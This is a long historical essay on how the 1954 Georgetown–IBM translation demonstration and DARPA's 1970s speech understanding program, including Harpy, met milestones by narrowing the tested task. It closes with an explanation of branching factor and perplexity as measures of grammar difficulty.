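# How government AI programs met their milestones by narrowing the task, and how to write milestones that resist it

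## What a milestone promises and how a task gets narrower

A milestone is a result that a program or company commits in writing to reach, usually by a set date. Agencies that fund research use milestones to decide whether to keep funding it. In artificial intelligence (AI), the same device is now also used outside research contracts. Developers publish conditions under which they will add safeguards to a model, and legislators write conditions that trigger legal duties. In each case, someone has to decide whether the stated result has occurred.

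Several government AI programs met their milestones on a much easier task than the one they were funded to do. Harpy, a speech recognizer, met its sponsor's target in 1976 by accepting only sentences that fitted a restrictive grammar. The Autonomous Land Vehicle, a robot truck of the 1980s, gave its first public demonstration on an empty test road. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, at times called ARPA) sponsored both. This arm of the US Department of Defense supplied most of the country's support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s, and it pays outside groups to do the work. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) recounts that the agency began with fairly open-ended grants to a few centers such as MIT and Stanford, and later moved toward applied projects with military uses.

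### Where the task can shrink

Suppose an agency wants a machine that turns any Russian technical paper into usable English without human help. That broad capability is the original aim, the reason somebody proposed or funded the work. Nobody can test the machine on every paper, so someone writes a specification, the list of conditions and scores that defines when the program has met its milestone. A team tests the machine against the specification. A judge then reaches a verdict, which has a consequence, perhaps another three years of funding.

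The task can get narrower at every step. Whoever writes the specification may put "chemistry papers" where the sponsor meant all of science. The people running the test may pick the shortest papers that qualify. The judge may pass a translation that no chemist could use. And an official who reads only the word "passed" may plan as though the machine could handle anything, which overstates what the test showed.

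Narrowing, as the word is used here, means any change that makes the tested task easier or smaller than the original aim while the claim of success stays the same. The imaginary translation program could do it in at least eight ways:

- Smaller inputs: the test papers draw on 250 words.
- Calmer surroundings: typists prepare clean copy, though real papers arrive as smudged print.
- Supplied knowledge, meaning information that the machine would have to find for itself in real use: someone marks in advance which sense of each ambiguous word the test requires.
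- Human help: an editor tidies the English before the judges see it.
- Selected cases: the builders choose the papers.
- Repeated attempts: the builders run each paper ten times with different settings and hand in the best version.
- Looser scoring: the judges count correct words, when the reader needed correct sentences.
- Dropped aims: the agency also wanted German, and the final report covers only Russian.

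A team that announces "the machine translates simple chemistry sentences from a list of 250 words" has scoped its test honestly, because it has shrunk the claim along with the task. Narrowing begins when the task shrinks but the claim doesn't. It becomes quiet narrowing when no one tells the people who rely on the result, or when they could not have seen it from the published record. The difference matters for assigning blame and choosing a remedy. Publishing the limits fixes quiet narrowing, but it does much less when the sponsor already had the limits in print and ignored them.

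People who want to pass a test tend to make it easier, often without any bad faith, because engineers with a deadline choose what they can build by then. People who don't want a positive result have the opposite incentive. Some AI companies have said they will add safeguards or stop if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. A company that would rather not stop has reason to set that level high, or to ask for more and more proof before conceding that a model has reached it. Similarly, if a law imposes duties only once a condition is met (a legal trigger), a company subject to it would gain from a condition so demanding that it is never met. Readers should therefore check whether the test was too easy when a program is said to have passed, and whether the condition was too hard to meet when a model is said to have stayed below a threshold.

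### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

On January 7, 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed English translations. Leon Dostert of Georgetown University and Cuthbert Hurd of IBM ran the joint project. Paul Garvin, a linguist, devised the translation rules, and Peter Sheridan wrote the program. IBM counted the work as part of its own research, so there was no government milestone to meet, but government officials attended the demonstration and federal funding followed.

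IBM called the result "an unqualified success" in its press release *701 Translator* (1954). Dostert told the audience that the experimenters considered it "definitely established" that machine translation was feasible. He predicted that within five years, perhaps three, it might be an accomplished fact in important areas of several languages, and guessed that scientific and technical literature in general might need as many as a hundred rules.

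The demonstration used six rules. Its dictionary held 250 entries, which included word endings as well as stems, so it covered fewer than 250 whole words. *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, by the historian of machine translation John Hutchins, gives the fullest account of what the machine did. Each dictionary entry had at most two English equivalents and up to three numerical codes. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* can belong to the word for angle or the word for coal. Its entry had the code 121, which made the program check the next entry for a 221 or a 222. In *ugla* the next entry is the ending *-a*, coded 222, so the program chose the stem's second equivalent, "angle." The ending also had the code 131, which made the program search backward for a 23. It found none, so it chose the ending's first equivalent, "of," and reversed the order to give "of angle."

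That rule at least follows a real difference between two Russian words, but much of the rest was tailored to the sentences being translated. The verb *yavlyayetsya* was translated as "appears" or "constitutes" depending on a code attached to the word just before it. Garvin gave one code to "Vladimir," who appears for work late in the morning, and another to "law" and "understanding," which constitute important things. In a sentence about the science of oxygen compounds, the code was on "compounds," though the subject of the verb is "science." Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery." A sentence stating that Vladimir is the director would use the same verb, and the code on his name would have selected "appears." This is a very pure case of supplied knowledge, because the dictionary entry for "Vladimir" already contained the choice of translation.

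IBM spoke of more than sixty sentences, and Hutchins has assembled 65 from various sources. Many are close variants, such as "They prepare TNT out of coal," "TNT is prepared out of coal" and "TNT is prepared out of stony coal." The sentences contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses, and nearly every verb was in the third person. Russian has no articles, so a translator into English must decide where to put "the" and "a", but Garvin mostly chose sentences that didn't need them.

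Members of the Georgetown group denied that the demonstration was a fake, and Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, mostly agrees about the chemistry sentences. With more dictionary entries, the same rules would have handled more sentences of the same patterns. But Garvin had written entries and codes specifically to produce the roughly twenty sentences on other subjects. All three translations at the top of IBM's press release came from those twenty or so sentences, and reporters preferred them to the ones about starch and crude oil.

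The machine's speed was also exaggerated. In its press release, IBM boasted of output at two and a half lines per second, which was the rated speed of the line printer, 150 lines a minute. Later in the same release, IBM said the machine translated one sentence every six or seven seconds. The *Christian Science Monitor* reported that it translated at about two and a half lines a second.

Most of the narrowing, though, was public from the first day. IBM disclosed the 250 words and the six rules. It reported Dostert's warning that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get out an English one, along with his description of the event as "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation," after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. It also explained that the linguists had written the sentences first and then worked out where to attach the codes to produce the right English. *It's all done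 by machine* (Ubell, 1954), on the front page of the *New York Herald Tribune*, mentioned the 250-word vocabulary in its opening sentence. *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954) gave *New York Times* readers the same figure, and in the next sentence told them there were "no foreseeable limits to the number of words" the device could store.

Outsiders could not easily see how little of the coding would carry over to other text. One British researcher complained in 1956 about the lack of information on how the system worked, and Garvin did not publish his list of 49 sentences, with 137 of the dictionary entries, until 1967. Other translation researchers had been dismissive from the start. They disliked announcing research through newspapers, and they suspected that the machine was reproducing stored sentences. In 1954, the agencies had access to both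 these doubts and published descriptions of the system's main limits. Hutchins finds that the Defense Department, the armed services and the CIA accepted the optimistic forecasts far too uncritically.

### From the demonstration to the ALPAC report

Georgetown did not get its first official grant until June 1956, when the National Science Foundation passed on funds from the CIA. The grant was about $400,000 over three years, and nearly $1.5 million more came later. The enlarged Georgetown team studied the 1954 codes for a few months and then abandoned them. By 1966, government agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work.

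That figure comes from the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, which the sponsors had set up to assess the field. ALPAC (1966) returned to the original aim and defined "machine translation" as going from source text to useful target text without a human translator or editor. It found that, by this definition, nobody had ever produced a machine translation of general scientific text. Georgetown had tried in 1962, after eight years of work, but needed human editors to correct the output. The corrected version took slightly longer than ordinary human translation and cost more. An Air Force unit also ran a translation machine with human editors, at $36 per thousand Russian words, while outside contractors charged $33.

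A strict definition can decide a verdict, and a more generous committee might have counted the Air Force system as a partial success. But the strictness seems fair here, because ALPAC was holding the field to its own claim. A year after the demonstration, Dostert had written that it showed no need to edit text before or after machine translation. ALPAC also had evidence from a 1965 reading test, in which people who read unedited machine translations of Russian physics papers scored 29 percent lower on comprehension and read 21 percent more slowly than people who read human translations.

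ALPAC then printed recent output from four systems next to eleven sentences it attributed to the 1954 demonstration. The older sentences read better, and one of the newer systems had translated the term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets." The committee called the early results on simple or selected text "deceptively encouraging" and concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation."

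Hutchins objects that the comparison was invalid, since the 1954 system was a showcase built for a small set of sentences and the later ones had to face whatever a Russian biologist had written. He is right that the contrast cannot show that the field had gone backward. It does show how much of the 1954 quality came from the choice of sentences, and the committee had labeled those sentences "simple, or selected" itself. (Their origin is a small puzzle. None of the eleven appears in the 1954 press reports or in Garvin's list, and Hutchins suspects that they come from another demonstration.)

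According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years and left the public with the message that machine translation was hopeless. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, counted only a few American institutions that still had projects. ALPAC had, however, recommended that agencies keep supporting computational linguistics as a science and not judge it by its usefulness to translators.

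### From narrow success to broad ability

The reasoning that carried people from sixty sentences to all of Russian science can be set out in steps.

1. The machine performed the narrow task.
2. The broad task differs from the narrow one only in amount: more words, more rules, more storage.
3. Each further amount will cost about as much as the last.
4. So the broad ability is a few years and a budget away.

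The first premise was true in January 1954. Plumb's remark about storage depends on the second, and Dostert's estimate of a hundred rules depends on both the second and the third. Those two premises turned out to be false. General text brought in negation, subordinate clauses and words with many senses, and more storage does not help a program choose among senses. Ten years later, Victor Yngve of MIT, who had spent that decade on the problem, wrote of a "semantic barrier" and said that adequate translation would have to wait until the machine could understand what it was translating.

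The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this pattern of inference the first-step fallacy. He took the term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had convened the 1952 conference that turned Dostert from a skeptic into an enthusiast. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes Dreyfus's definition of the fallacy as the claim that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" with AI at its far end, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. He was objecting to the second premise, since climbing higher is real improvement at climbing but no amount of it leads to a rocket.

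Allen Klinger, a computer scientist at UCLA, made the same argument from inside the field in 1975. Programs of the early 1970s could hold something like a conversation about toy blocks on a table or rocks from the moon. In *Recent Computer Science Research in Natural Language Processing*, Klinger doubted that such specialized vocabularies were complex enough to compare with real language, or that the programs could be extended to it. As the language becomes more natural, the number of times a program must rework the grammar of a sentence can grow explosively, which casts doubt on the third premise. He also reported figures showing how much a restricted subject contributes to a score. Hearsay, a speech system at Carnegie Mellon, identified 89 percent of words correctly in 1973, on tasks with vocabularies of 28 to 76 words. Without the knowledge of grammar and meaning that its builders had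 given it, it identified 44 percent.

A good reply to all this is that engineering begins with restricted problems. Before he had built anything, Dostert argued that an actual experiment, limited in scope, would teach more than trying to settle a vast problem in theory. Nobody had run a translation program of this kind on a commercial computer before 1954. Garvin maintained that his rules, though crude, dealt with the two decisions every translator faces, which word to choose and where to put it. Klinger himself judged the small prototypes to be "useful achievements of engineering," and noted that a company was already selling a machine that recognized isolated words with 98.5 percent accuracy. AI researchers also resented the charge of fallacy. Papert (1968) answered it in an MIT memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies."

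The reply supports starting small but not the forecast, which needs separate evidence that the method will extend to broader tasks. Methods sometimes do extend. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* includes GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, among its examples of supposed first steps, but that example now weakens the skeptics' case. Developers kept enlarging and refining the same kind of model and its abilities broadened, so Dreyfus's monkey is a poor guide to cases like GPT-3.

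In the 1950s, a sponsor could have looked for such evidence in a system's design. By 1956 a Soviet institute had a translation program about as modest as Georgetown's, with 952 English words and 1,073 Russian ones. But its builders had kept the grammar rules separate from the dictionary and marked each word as a noun, a verb or an adjective, which the Georgetown codes never did. Hutchins judges that the Soviet system could easily be extended to new subjects, and its principles guided later work. A sponsor could also have asked to choose the sentences. In 1961, at a conference in Teddington, England, a company run by a former member of the Georgetown project showed excellent translations from *Pravda*. Audience members offered other Russian texts, but the demonstrators refused to run them.

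## Setting the target: the speech understanding program, 1971–1976

In October 1969 John Pierce, a Bell Telephone Laboratories engineer who had chaired the ALPAC committee, published a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. In the abstract, reprinted in IEEE's *Speech Rec* (2021), he granted that the field had glamor and money but wrote that results "have been less glamorous." He thought a general-purpose recognizer was far away and found the special-purpose ones severely limited. He was ruder in the letter itself, where he compared the field with schemes for "extracting gold from the sea, or going to the moon," as quoted in kube-dojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned online history. He also wrote that most speech recognition researchers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers."

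Pierce's letter contained an argument as well as insults. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a retrospective named after the letter, recounts Pierce's example of a conversation on a noisy train. A native English speaker can follow it, but a foreigner who speaks fluent English cannot, though both hear the same sound. The native speaker must be filling in the gaps from knowledge of the language. Pierce concluded that a general recognizer would need roughly a native speaker's intelligence and command of the language, which no machine had. Furui adds that the letter stopped speech recognition research at Bell Labs for several years, until Fumitada Itakura, a visitor from the Japanese telephone company NTT, restarted it.

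A November 1969 reply in the computer files of John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, points out that a person talking to a computer can sensibly say only certain things, and that a program can know those restrictions as well as a person can (SAILDART, 1969). This turned out to be the idea behind the government's program. If a machine could not have a native speaker's knowledge, its builders could limit what people said to it until the knowledge it had was enough.

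Lawrence Roberts, who directed DARPA's computing office, wanted a machine that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. A National Academy of Sciences committee, also under Pierce, advised against the project. According to the National Research Council, Roberts remembered Pierce saying that no one could make a computer understand human speech. Roberts went ahead in 1971, committing $3 million a year for five years and intending to continue the program for another five.

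### The 1971 specifications

Before spending the money, Roberts asked a group of specialists whether they could build such a machine. One of them, William Woods of the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), described the request four years later at a meeting of contractors and government officials. According to his account in Science Applications Inc's *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975), the machine had to handle 10,000 words, any number of speakers and noisy input while keeping up with the talker, and it had to be ready within three years. After a couple of days of discussion, the specialists answered, "No, we can't do that at all." They thought they had a good chance if they got five years and "a reasonable set of objectives."

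The study group, led by Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), published its report in May 1971. The group printed its initial list beside the list it was willing to attempt. The table below follows kube-dojo's account of the two lists and uses Woods's recollection for the speakers, noise and speed entries in the initial one.

| | Initial specification | Final specification |
|---|---|---|
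| Vocabulary | 10,000 words | 1,000 words, "slightly selected" |
| Sound | Telephone, with noise | Good microphone in a quiet room |
| Speakers | Anyone | Many cooperative speakers of General American dialect |
| Speed | Real time | A few times real time |
| Date | 1973 | 1976 |

The final list had further conditions, 19 in all. The sentences could follow a "highly artificial syntax," so the builders could decide which word orders to allow. They could also tune the machine slightly to each speaker. The group had considered four uses. It ruled out the most ambitious, a machine that would advise computer users, but would accept one that looked up records or answered questions about a computer's status. Finally, the machine had to make less than 10 percent semantic error. A semantic error is a failure to carry out what the speaker meant, whether or not the machine recognized every word. If someone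 asks for "the papers on chess" and the machine recognizes only "papers on chess," it has missed a word but made no semantic error. The group gave the whole package a "moderate chance of success."

Nearly every change made the task easier, and the group said so in its report, which CMU issued in 1971 and a commercial publisher reissued as a book, *Speech understanding systems* (Newell, Barnett and Forgie, 1973). Roberts and the contractors had the reduced list before he paid for the work. This was honest scoping, but it could still turn into narrowing later if someone reported that "the speech program succeeded" to a person who remembered only the 10,000 words.

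Restricting the language also had some scientific support. Early in the program, researchers gave people spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in speech over time, and asked them to label the individual sounds. Woods reported that the readers got about 25 percent of the sounds wrong, even though they could name several candidates for each. In a second experiment, readers who could also search a computerized vocabulary for words that fitted their partial labels, and use their own sense of which words belonged together, identified 96 percent of the words. Nearly all their remaining mistakes confused "a" with "the." The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts sounds and the other counts words, but they support Pierce's point about the train, because the sound alone was not enough even for human experts. A speech machine needed knowledge of the language, and in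 1971 the practical way to provide it was to write it in by hand for a small language.

The specification set numbers for vocabulary and errors, but not for how artificial the syntax could be. A contractor could satisfy it with a grammar that allowed two possible words at each point in a sentence or two hundred, with the same 1,000-word vocabulary. Dennis Klatt, a speech scientist who sat on the study group, reviewed the finished program in 1977. According to Kender's summary in *An Annotated Bibliography of Natural Language and Speech Understanding Systems* (1977), Klatt noted that the specification also did not require a task that mattered in the real world, a reasonable cost, or a "habitable" language, meaning one that people can keep to without constantly straying outside it.

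The group's membership may help explain these choices. Newell and Raj Reddy worked at CMU, Woods at BBN, Jeffrey Barnett at System Development Corporation (SDC) and James Forgie at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. All four institutions later received major contracts under the program, so at least five of the nine people who wrote the target came from institutions that would have to meet it. They also knew more than almost anyone about what was possible, and without them Roberts might have funded a three-year project with no chance of success. But a sponsor in this position would benefit from including at least one member whose job is to ask what a user would need.

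DARPA also started the program before anyone had worked out the full details of how to measure performance, according to the National Research Council. The report by Newell's group had called for publicly available speech data of known structure, and warned that without such data "it will never be possible to understand the claims or their basis." But the contractors built systems for different tasks. CMU's retrieved documents, BBN's managed a travel budget, and the one that SDC built with the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) answered questions about warships. Only the two CMU systems were put through the same task, although the kube-dojo history credits the program with doing this for rival designs generally. Reddy complained in a 1976 survey, which Kender also summarizes, that the projects had too little data in common for easy comparison.

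### How Harpy worked

Bruce Lowerre, a doctoral student of Reddy's, built Harpy from the best parts of two earlier CMU programs, Hearsay-I and Dragon. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* describes these programs. Hearsay-I, from 1972, could take spoken chess moves, and it used the board position to rule out interpretations that made no sense. It got 7 percent of words wrong on chess, for which its builders had trained it carefully, and 45 percent wrong over a wide range of tasks. Dragon, which James Baker demonstrated in 1974, stored all its information about a task in one large network and searched the whole network. It was more accurate than Hearsay-I but five to ten times slower.

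Harpy kept Dragon's idea of a single network. A toy example shows how to build one. Suppose users may say "give me" or "show me," then "papers" or "abstracts," then "about," then "chess" or "vision." This grammar has eight words and allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sentences, each five words long. If the words could come in any order, with repeats, there would be 8⁵ = 32,768 five-word sequences. The grammar rules out all but eight before anybody speaks.

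The builder next replaces each word in the network with the sequences of speech sounds that people use to pronounce it, and adds the altered sounds that occur where one word runs into the next. Finally, the builder merges stretches that several sentences share. In the finished network, every path from start to end is one acceptable pronunciation of one permitted sentence. Reddy calls this compiling the knowledge because it is all done ahead of time.

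When someone talks, Harpy cuts the sound into short segments and compares each one with stored templates of that speaker's sounds. It moves forward through the network one segment at a time and keeps a running score for each path. Dragon had shown that following every path was slow, but following only the best one would be risky, because a mumbled first word could send the program down the wrong branch permanently. Harpy used a compromise now called beam search, which keeps the best path and those that score nearly as well after each segment, drops the rest, and never has to backtrack. This made Harpy much faster than Dragon. Unlike Dragon, though, it isn't guaranteed to find the best match in the network, because it can drop the correct sentence if the opening sounds bad enough.

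At the end, Harpy reads off the words along the best remaining path, so it can only choose among sentences that its builders' grammar allows. In Klatt's words, "Harpy is essentially a verification strategy." Klatt also judged that the sparse network mattered more to its success than its ability to identify sounds, since its acoustic stage was only about 40 percent accurate. Harpy thus relied heavily on knowledge its builders supplied. It was excellent engineering, and compiling the knowledge and searching with a beam were both advances. But because of this design, a score on one grammar is weak evidence of how Harpy would do on a looser one.

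### The September 1976 results

CMU had Harpy working on its final task on August 13, 1976, six weeks before the demonstration. Its vocabulary was 1,011 words, all for retrieving documents. Five people spoke to it, three men and two women, through a close-talking microphone in a room of computer terminals. Each had first recorded 20 to 30 sentences so that the builders could tune the system to their voice. Reddy reports that it got 3 percent of words wrong and had a semantic error rate of 5 percent, half the rate the specification allowed.

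Harpy also beat the speed target when measured by the number of instructions it used. The specification's "few times real time" assumed a computer that could execute 100 million instructions per second, which Reddy converted into a budget of about 300 million instructions for each second of speech. CMU's machine ran at 0.35 million instructions per second, and Harpy took 80 seconds on it to process one second of speech. Harpy therefore used 80 × 0.35 = 28 million instructions per second of speech, less than a tenth of the budget, but a three-second request took four minutes. Counting instructions was a fair way to judge the method, since faster computers were on the way. An official who came to see a working device would have judged it by the four-minute wait. According to kube-dojo, CMU put the cost at about five dollars a sentence.

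Whether Harpy met some other conditions depends on how generously one reads them. The specification required "many" speakers, and Harpy had five. It allowed "slight" tuning, and later accounts differ on whether tuning with 20 or 30 sentences per person was slight or substantial.

Another test by Reddy's group gives some idea of how much these conditions mattered. Harpy had to recognize strings of spoken digits, a vocabulary of about ten words. With templates made for each speaker, it got 2 percent of the digits wrong. With one common set of templates for 20 speakers, ten of them new to the system, the error rate rose to 7 percent. Over the telephone it went as high as 11 percent. Adding unfamiliar speakers and a telephone line, both closer to Roberts's original list of conditions, therefore raised the error rate more than fivefold at worst, even with this small vocabulary. The test did not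 measure the effect with 1,000 words, but there is no reason to expect it to be smaller.

The choice of test sentences also affected the results. At the November 1975 workshop, Reddy gave early results for Harpy on a programming-language task with three speakers. It got 80 to 100 percent of sentences right on what were apparently the training sentences (the minutes print "timing sentences"), but only 25 to 48 percent on separate test sentences. Reddy told the same meeting that high accuracy took careful tuning and a great many runs on training data. These preliminary figures are weak evidence about the final system, because they came from a harder task and Harpy had ten more months of work ahead. But the gap shows why a specification should state whether the builders may see the test sentences first.

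CMU's other entry, Hearsay-II, was intended to respond sensibly even when a speaker strayed from a fixed grammar, which Harpy could not do. Separate programs for syllables, words, grammar and so on posted their guesses on a shared data structure called a blackboard and built on each other's entries. AI researchers later used this design in other fields. On the 1,011-word task with Harpy's simple grammar, Reddy gives Hearsay-II's semantic error as about 16 percent. With a richer grammar, its semantic error was 26 percent, and it got at least one word wrong in 42 percent of sentences. Scoring by meaning therefore helped it in 16 of every 100 sentences, where it misheard something but still did what the speaker wanted. It ran 2 to 20 times slower than Harpy.

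Both runs used the same 1,011-word vocabulary, so loosening the grammar alone raised semantic error by ten percentage points. The specification did not require contractors to use the looser grammar. These results were measured on about 100 sentences of training data, so they are more likely to overstate the system's performance than to understate it.

Even the published scores conflict. A steering committee reviewed the program in April 1977, and Kender's summary of its report gives Hearsay-II 91 percent semantic accuracy, or 9 percent error. Hearsay-II met the target by that figure but clearly missed it by Reddy's. The summary also gives Harpy 97 percent semantic accuracy and 91 percent word accuracy, while Reddy reports 95 and 97 percent, respectively. Kender may have attached some numbers to the wrong measure, since 97 percent is Reddy's figure for word accuracy. The Hearsay-II discrepancy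 is harder to explain, and Reddy writes at one point that Hearsay-II achieved "similar accuracy" to Harpy. An agreed set of test sentences and one scoring procedure would have produced a single number to report.

The other two systems, from BBN and SDC, did worse on tasks that were probably harder. Klatt found the grammar of BBN's system, HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), more general than the others and suggested that BBN had not had enough time to optimize it. Klatt was not certain why SDC's system failed, but one possibility was that its grammar relied on small words such as "of" and "the," which people barely pronounce. The steering committee noted that both systems were less accurate than CMU's but used less constrained grammars. Ranking all four systems by error rate alone would be misleading, because they were tested on different tasks.

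Sources disagree on whether the SDC system took a test at all. The National Research Council states that the system SRI and SDC developed together was never tested. Klatt lists an SDC system among four completed ones and discusses its failure. SRI's final report, Walker, Paxton and colleagues (1976), in *Speech Understanding Research*, goes some way to explaining this. SDC handled the sound and SRI handled grammar, meaning and dialogue, and the combined program ran on SDC's computer. Immediately after the partners got it working, SDC's computer facility was removed. In the last week they managed to collect data on the acoustic parts. SRI then tested its own parts with a simulation standing in for the missing ones. The full joint system therefore never got a proper trial, and whatever Klatt assessed under SDC's name was probably a different or partial version. (The National Research Council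 also names Hearsay-I as CMU's second system at the 1976 demonstration. It must mean Hearsay-II, since CMU had shown Hearsay-I four years earlier.)

### Success, failure and the missing follow-on

Reddy argued that the program was a success because in 1976 a system met the target that a group had written down in 1971. He called this one of the few five-year predictions in AI research to come true "on time and within budget." The steering committee also reported success, and Klatt agreed that Harpy had met or exceeded the specification.

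Reddy also wrote that Harpy satisfied the "original specifications," meaning the final list in the 1971 report, which called for 1,000 words and an artificial syntax. Roberts's list was older and much harder. Reddy's paper states the reduced conditions openly, but a reader who remembered only the phrase "original specifications" would think DARPA had got what it first asked for. The paper also acknowledges that Harpy's design was "not easily extendable" to more complex syntax and vocabularies of over 10,000 words, the size Roberts had wanted, because the network took up so much memory. Reddy did not think this was insurmountable, and CMU was already working on a version that kept the network in slower, cheaper storage.

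Some researchers, including research managers at DARPA, believed the program had failed to meet its objectives. The National Research Council traces their view to the unsettled test procedure. DARPA ended the program in 1976 and did not fund the second five years.

J. C. R. Licklider, who had earlier run the DARPA computing office and had served on Newell's study group, gave a different explanation in a 1988 interview. He said that the project "met its main objectives, but that wasn't enough to save it." In his view it had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device," and many people felt that speech understanding was ahead of its time. His account fits the rest of the record better than simply calling the project a failure. The specification required a research prototype that handled a small language in a quiet room, and CMU delivered one. DARPA managers who had to justify another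 five years to the Defense Department needed something they could show to a general, which the specification did not require.

Money was short in any case. Ten months before the demonstration, Major Carlstrom of DARPA told the contractors that funding was reaching "a very strained point" and would probably be hard to keep at the same level. A general reduction in DARPA funds had already forced SRI to postpone one of its two planned tasks, helping people maintain electromechanical equipment, and concentrate on the warship task. So the follow-on was in doubt before anyone had a score for the final system. Its cancellation doesn't prove that DARPA saw through an easy test, though doubts about the test can't have helped.

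At the same meeting, Woods acknowledged that the contractors had not dealt with complicated noise or with speakers of different backgrounds. He said they had concentrated on what was cost-effective and "most able to be done." Reddy said that accuracy varied with the branching factor, the average number of words the grammar allows next. Carlstrom attended, along with people from the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the National Security Agency. So by late 1975 the sponsor had heard from the builders what the program was leaving out and that the choice of grammar affected the score.

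A more basic criticism is that DARPA should not have set such a target at all. The computer scientist Mark Stefik wrote in 1985 that some observers saw in the program's end "the dangers of prematurely imposing short-term goals and milestones" on an underdeveloped field. Klatt's review gives this criticism some support, since Klatt thought the program had succeeded by simplifying the problem with constraints on grammar and meaning, and had contributed less to the science of speech as a result. The contrast between CMU's two systems also supports it. Hearsay-II, the group's major research effort for three years, aimed at the looser speech that real users produce, while Harpy gave up that aim and scored better.

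Newell thought performance targets were a research method as well as a way to police research. The 1971 report said the main purpose of public data was to make progress "by understanding success and failure," rather than to assign credit. In a 1975 tutorial, Newell listed methods for finding out why a system performed as it did, including running it against a benchmark and removing a component to measure the loss. CMU did some of this by building grammars of varying difficulty for the same vocabulary, and Klatt singled out these grammars as a powerful aid to analysis. Klatt also counted scientific advances in a dozen areas, including Harpy's beam search and Hearsay-II's blackboard.

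I think the results support Newell's side of this argument, since the program's limits would not be visible without an explicit target.

 

Anyone can work out from the published record what Harpy did and under what conditions. The target's weak point was that it set no number for the difficulty of the grammar. If the 1971 report had fixed that as firmly as the size of the vocabulary, the contractors could not have met the target by choosing an easy grammar. Hearsay-II missed the target by a wide margin on the richer of CMU's two grammars.

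### When machines reached the original aim

DARPA returned to large-scale speech research in 1984, but people from its 1970s program were the first to sell a machine on the scale Roberts had imagined. James Baker, the author of Dragon, and Janet Baker left CMU for IBM in 1975. There they built a program that could recognize continuous speech from a 1,000-word vocabulary but took about an hour to process each sentence. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982 and won the first of several DARPA contracts in 1986. By 1990 the company could demonstrate a personal computer recognizing continuous speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary.

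In July 1997 Dragon Systems released Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which took general dictation without requiring pauses between words and had a vocabulary of 23,000 words. That was more than twice what Roberts had asked for, and it came 24 years after the date on the initial specification and 21 years after Harpy passed its test. By 1999 the brokerage Charles Schwab had a separate telephone system that gave callers stock quotes, recognized the names of 13,000 securities and coped with the major regional accents of the United States. Its vocabulary was large, but callers could make only a narrow range of requests. Together the two products covered most of Roberts's list, though neither did so alone, and ordinary phones now do both jobs.

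Pierce had expected general recognition to require something close to a native speaker's understanding. The Bakers instead relied on statistics, such as the probability that two or three given words would follow one another in English. Dragon's network contained probabilities for moving from one state to the next. Lowerre and Reddy removed these probabilities when they built Harpy, which met the 1976 target.

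## Measuring how hard the test is: grammars, perplexity and shared tests

The contractors in DARPA's speech program measured the difficulty of a grammar by its branching factor, the average number of words allowed next. Frederick Jelinek ran the speech recognition group at IBM, which attended the program's meetings but did not compete. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) called the branching factor a "false measure" and recalled that his group had introduced perplexity to replace it.

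### Counting a recognizer's choices

A recognizer with a 1,000-word vocabulary has an easy task if its grammar has already ruled out 990 of the words. *Speech Recognition* (2013), a handbook chapter, uses a stock-price system as its example of a large vocabulary with little real choice. A caller may name any of thousands of companies, but only at one place in the request.

The toy grammar used earlier to explain Harpy, with sentences such as "show me papers about chess," is small enough to measure by hand. At the first word the speaker has two options, at the second only one ("me"), and so on: 2, 1, 2, 1, 2. If b₁ to bₙ are the numbers of options at the n points in a sentence, the branching factor is their ordinary average:

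B = (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ) / n = (2 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 1.6

Perplexity starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced in information theory. Let P(W) be the probability that a speaker says sentence W. The entropy of the language, in bits per sentence, is a sum over all the sentences:

H = −Σ P(W) log₂ P(W)

If the toy grammar's eight sentences are equally likely, each has probability 1/8 and H comes to 3 bits. That is the number of yes-or-no questions a listener would need to ask to pin down the sentence (Give or show? Papers or abstracts? Chess or vision?). Perplexity spreads this uncertainty over the words and turns it back into a number of choices:

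PP = 2^(H/n) = 2^(3/5) ≈ 1.52

A speaker who chose freely among 1.52 words at each of five points would have 1.52⁵ = 8 sentences, which is the right total. (In the 2009 lecture, Jelinek prints the formula with the entropy of the whole sentence, without dividing by n. On that version the toy grammar would score 8, so anyone comparing two perplexities should check that both are per word.)

The two measures nearly agree here, but a small change to the grammar can make them differ widely. Suppose users may name any of 1,000 topics in the last position, where they previously had only chess and vision. The numbers of options are now 2, 1, 2, 1 and 1,000, so the branching factor, which is their average, is 201.2. The number of possible sentences is 2 × 2 × 1,000 = 4,000, and the perplexity is the fifth root of that, about 5.25. The branching factor is much larger because it is an arithmetic mean,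 which one long list can raise sharply. Perplexity is a geometric mean when the options are equally likely, which suits the problem better because the number of possible sentences is the product of the numbers of options.

| Grammar | Vocabulary | Branching factor | Perplexity | Five-word sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy grammar | 8 | 1.6 | 1.52 | 8 |
| Toy grammar with 1,000 topics | 1,006 | 201.2 | 5.25 | 4,000 |
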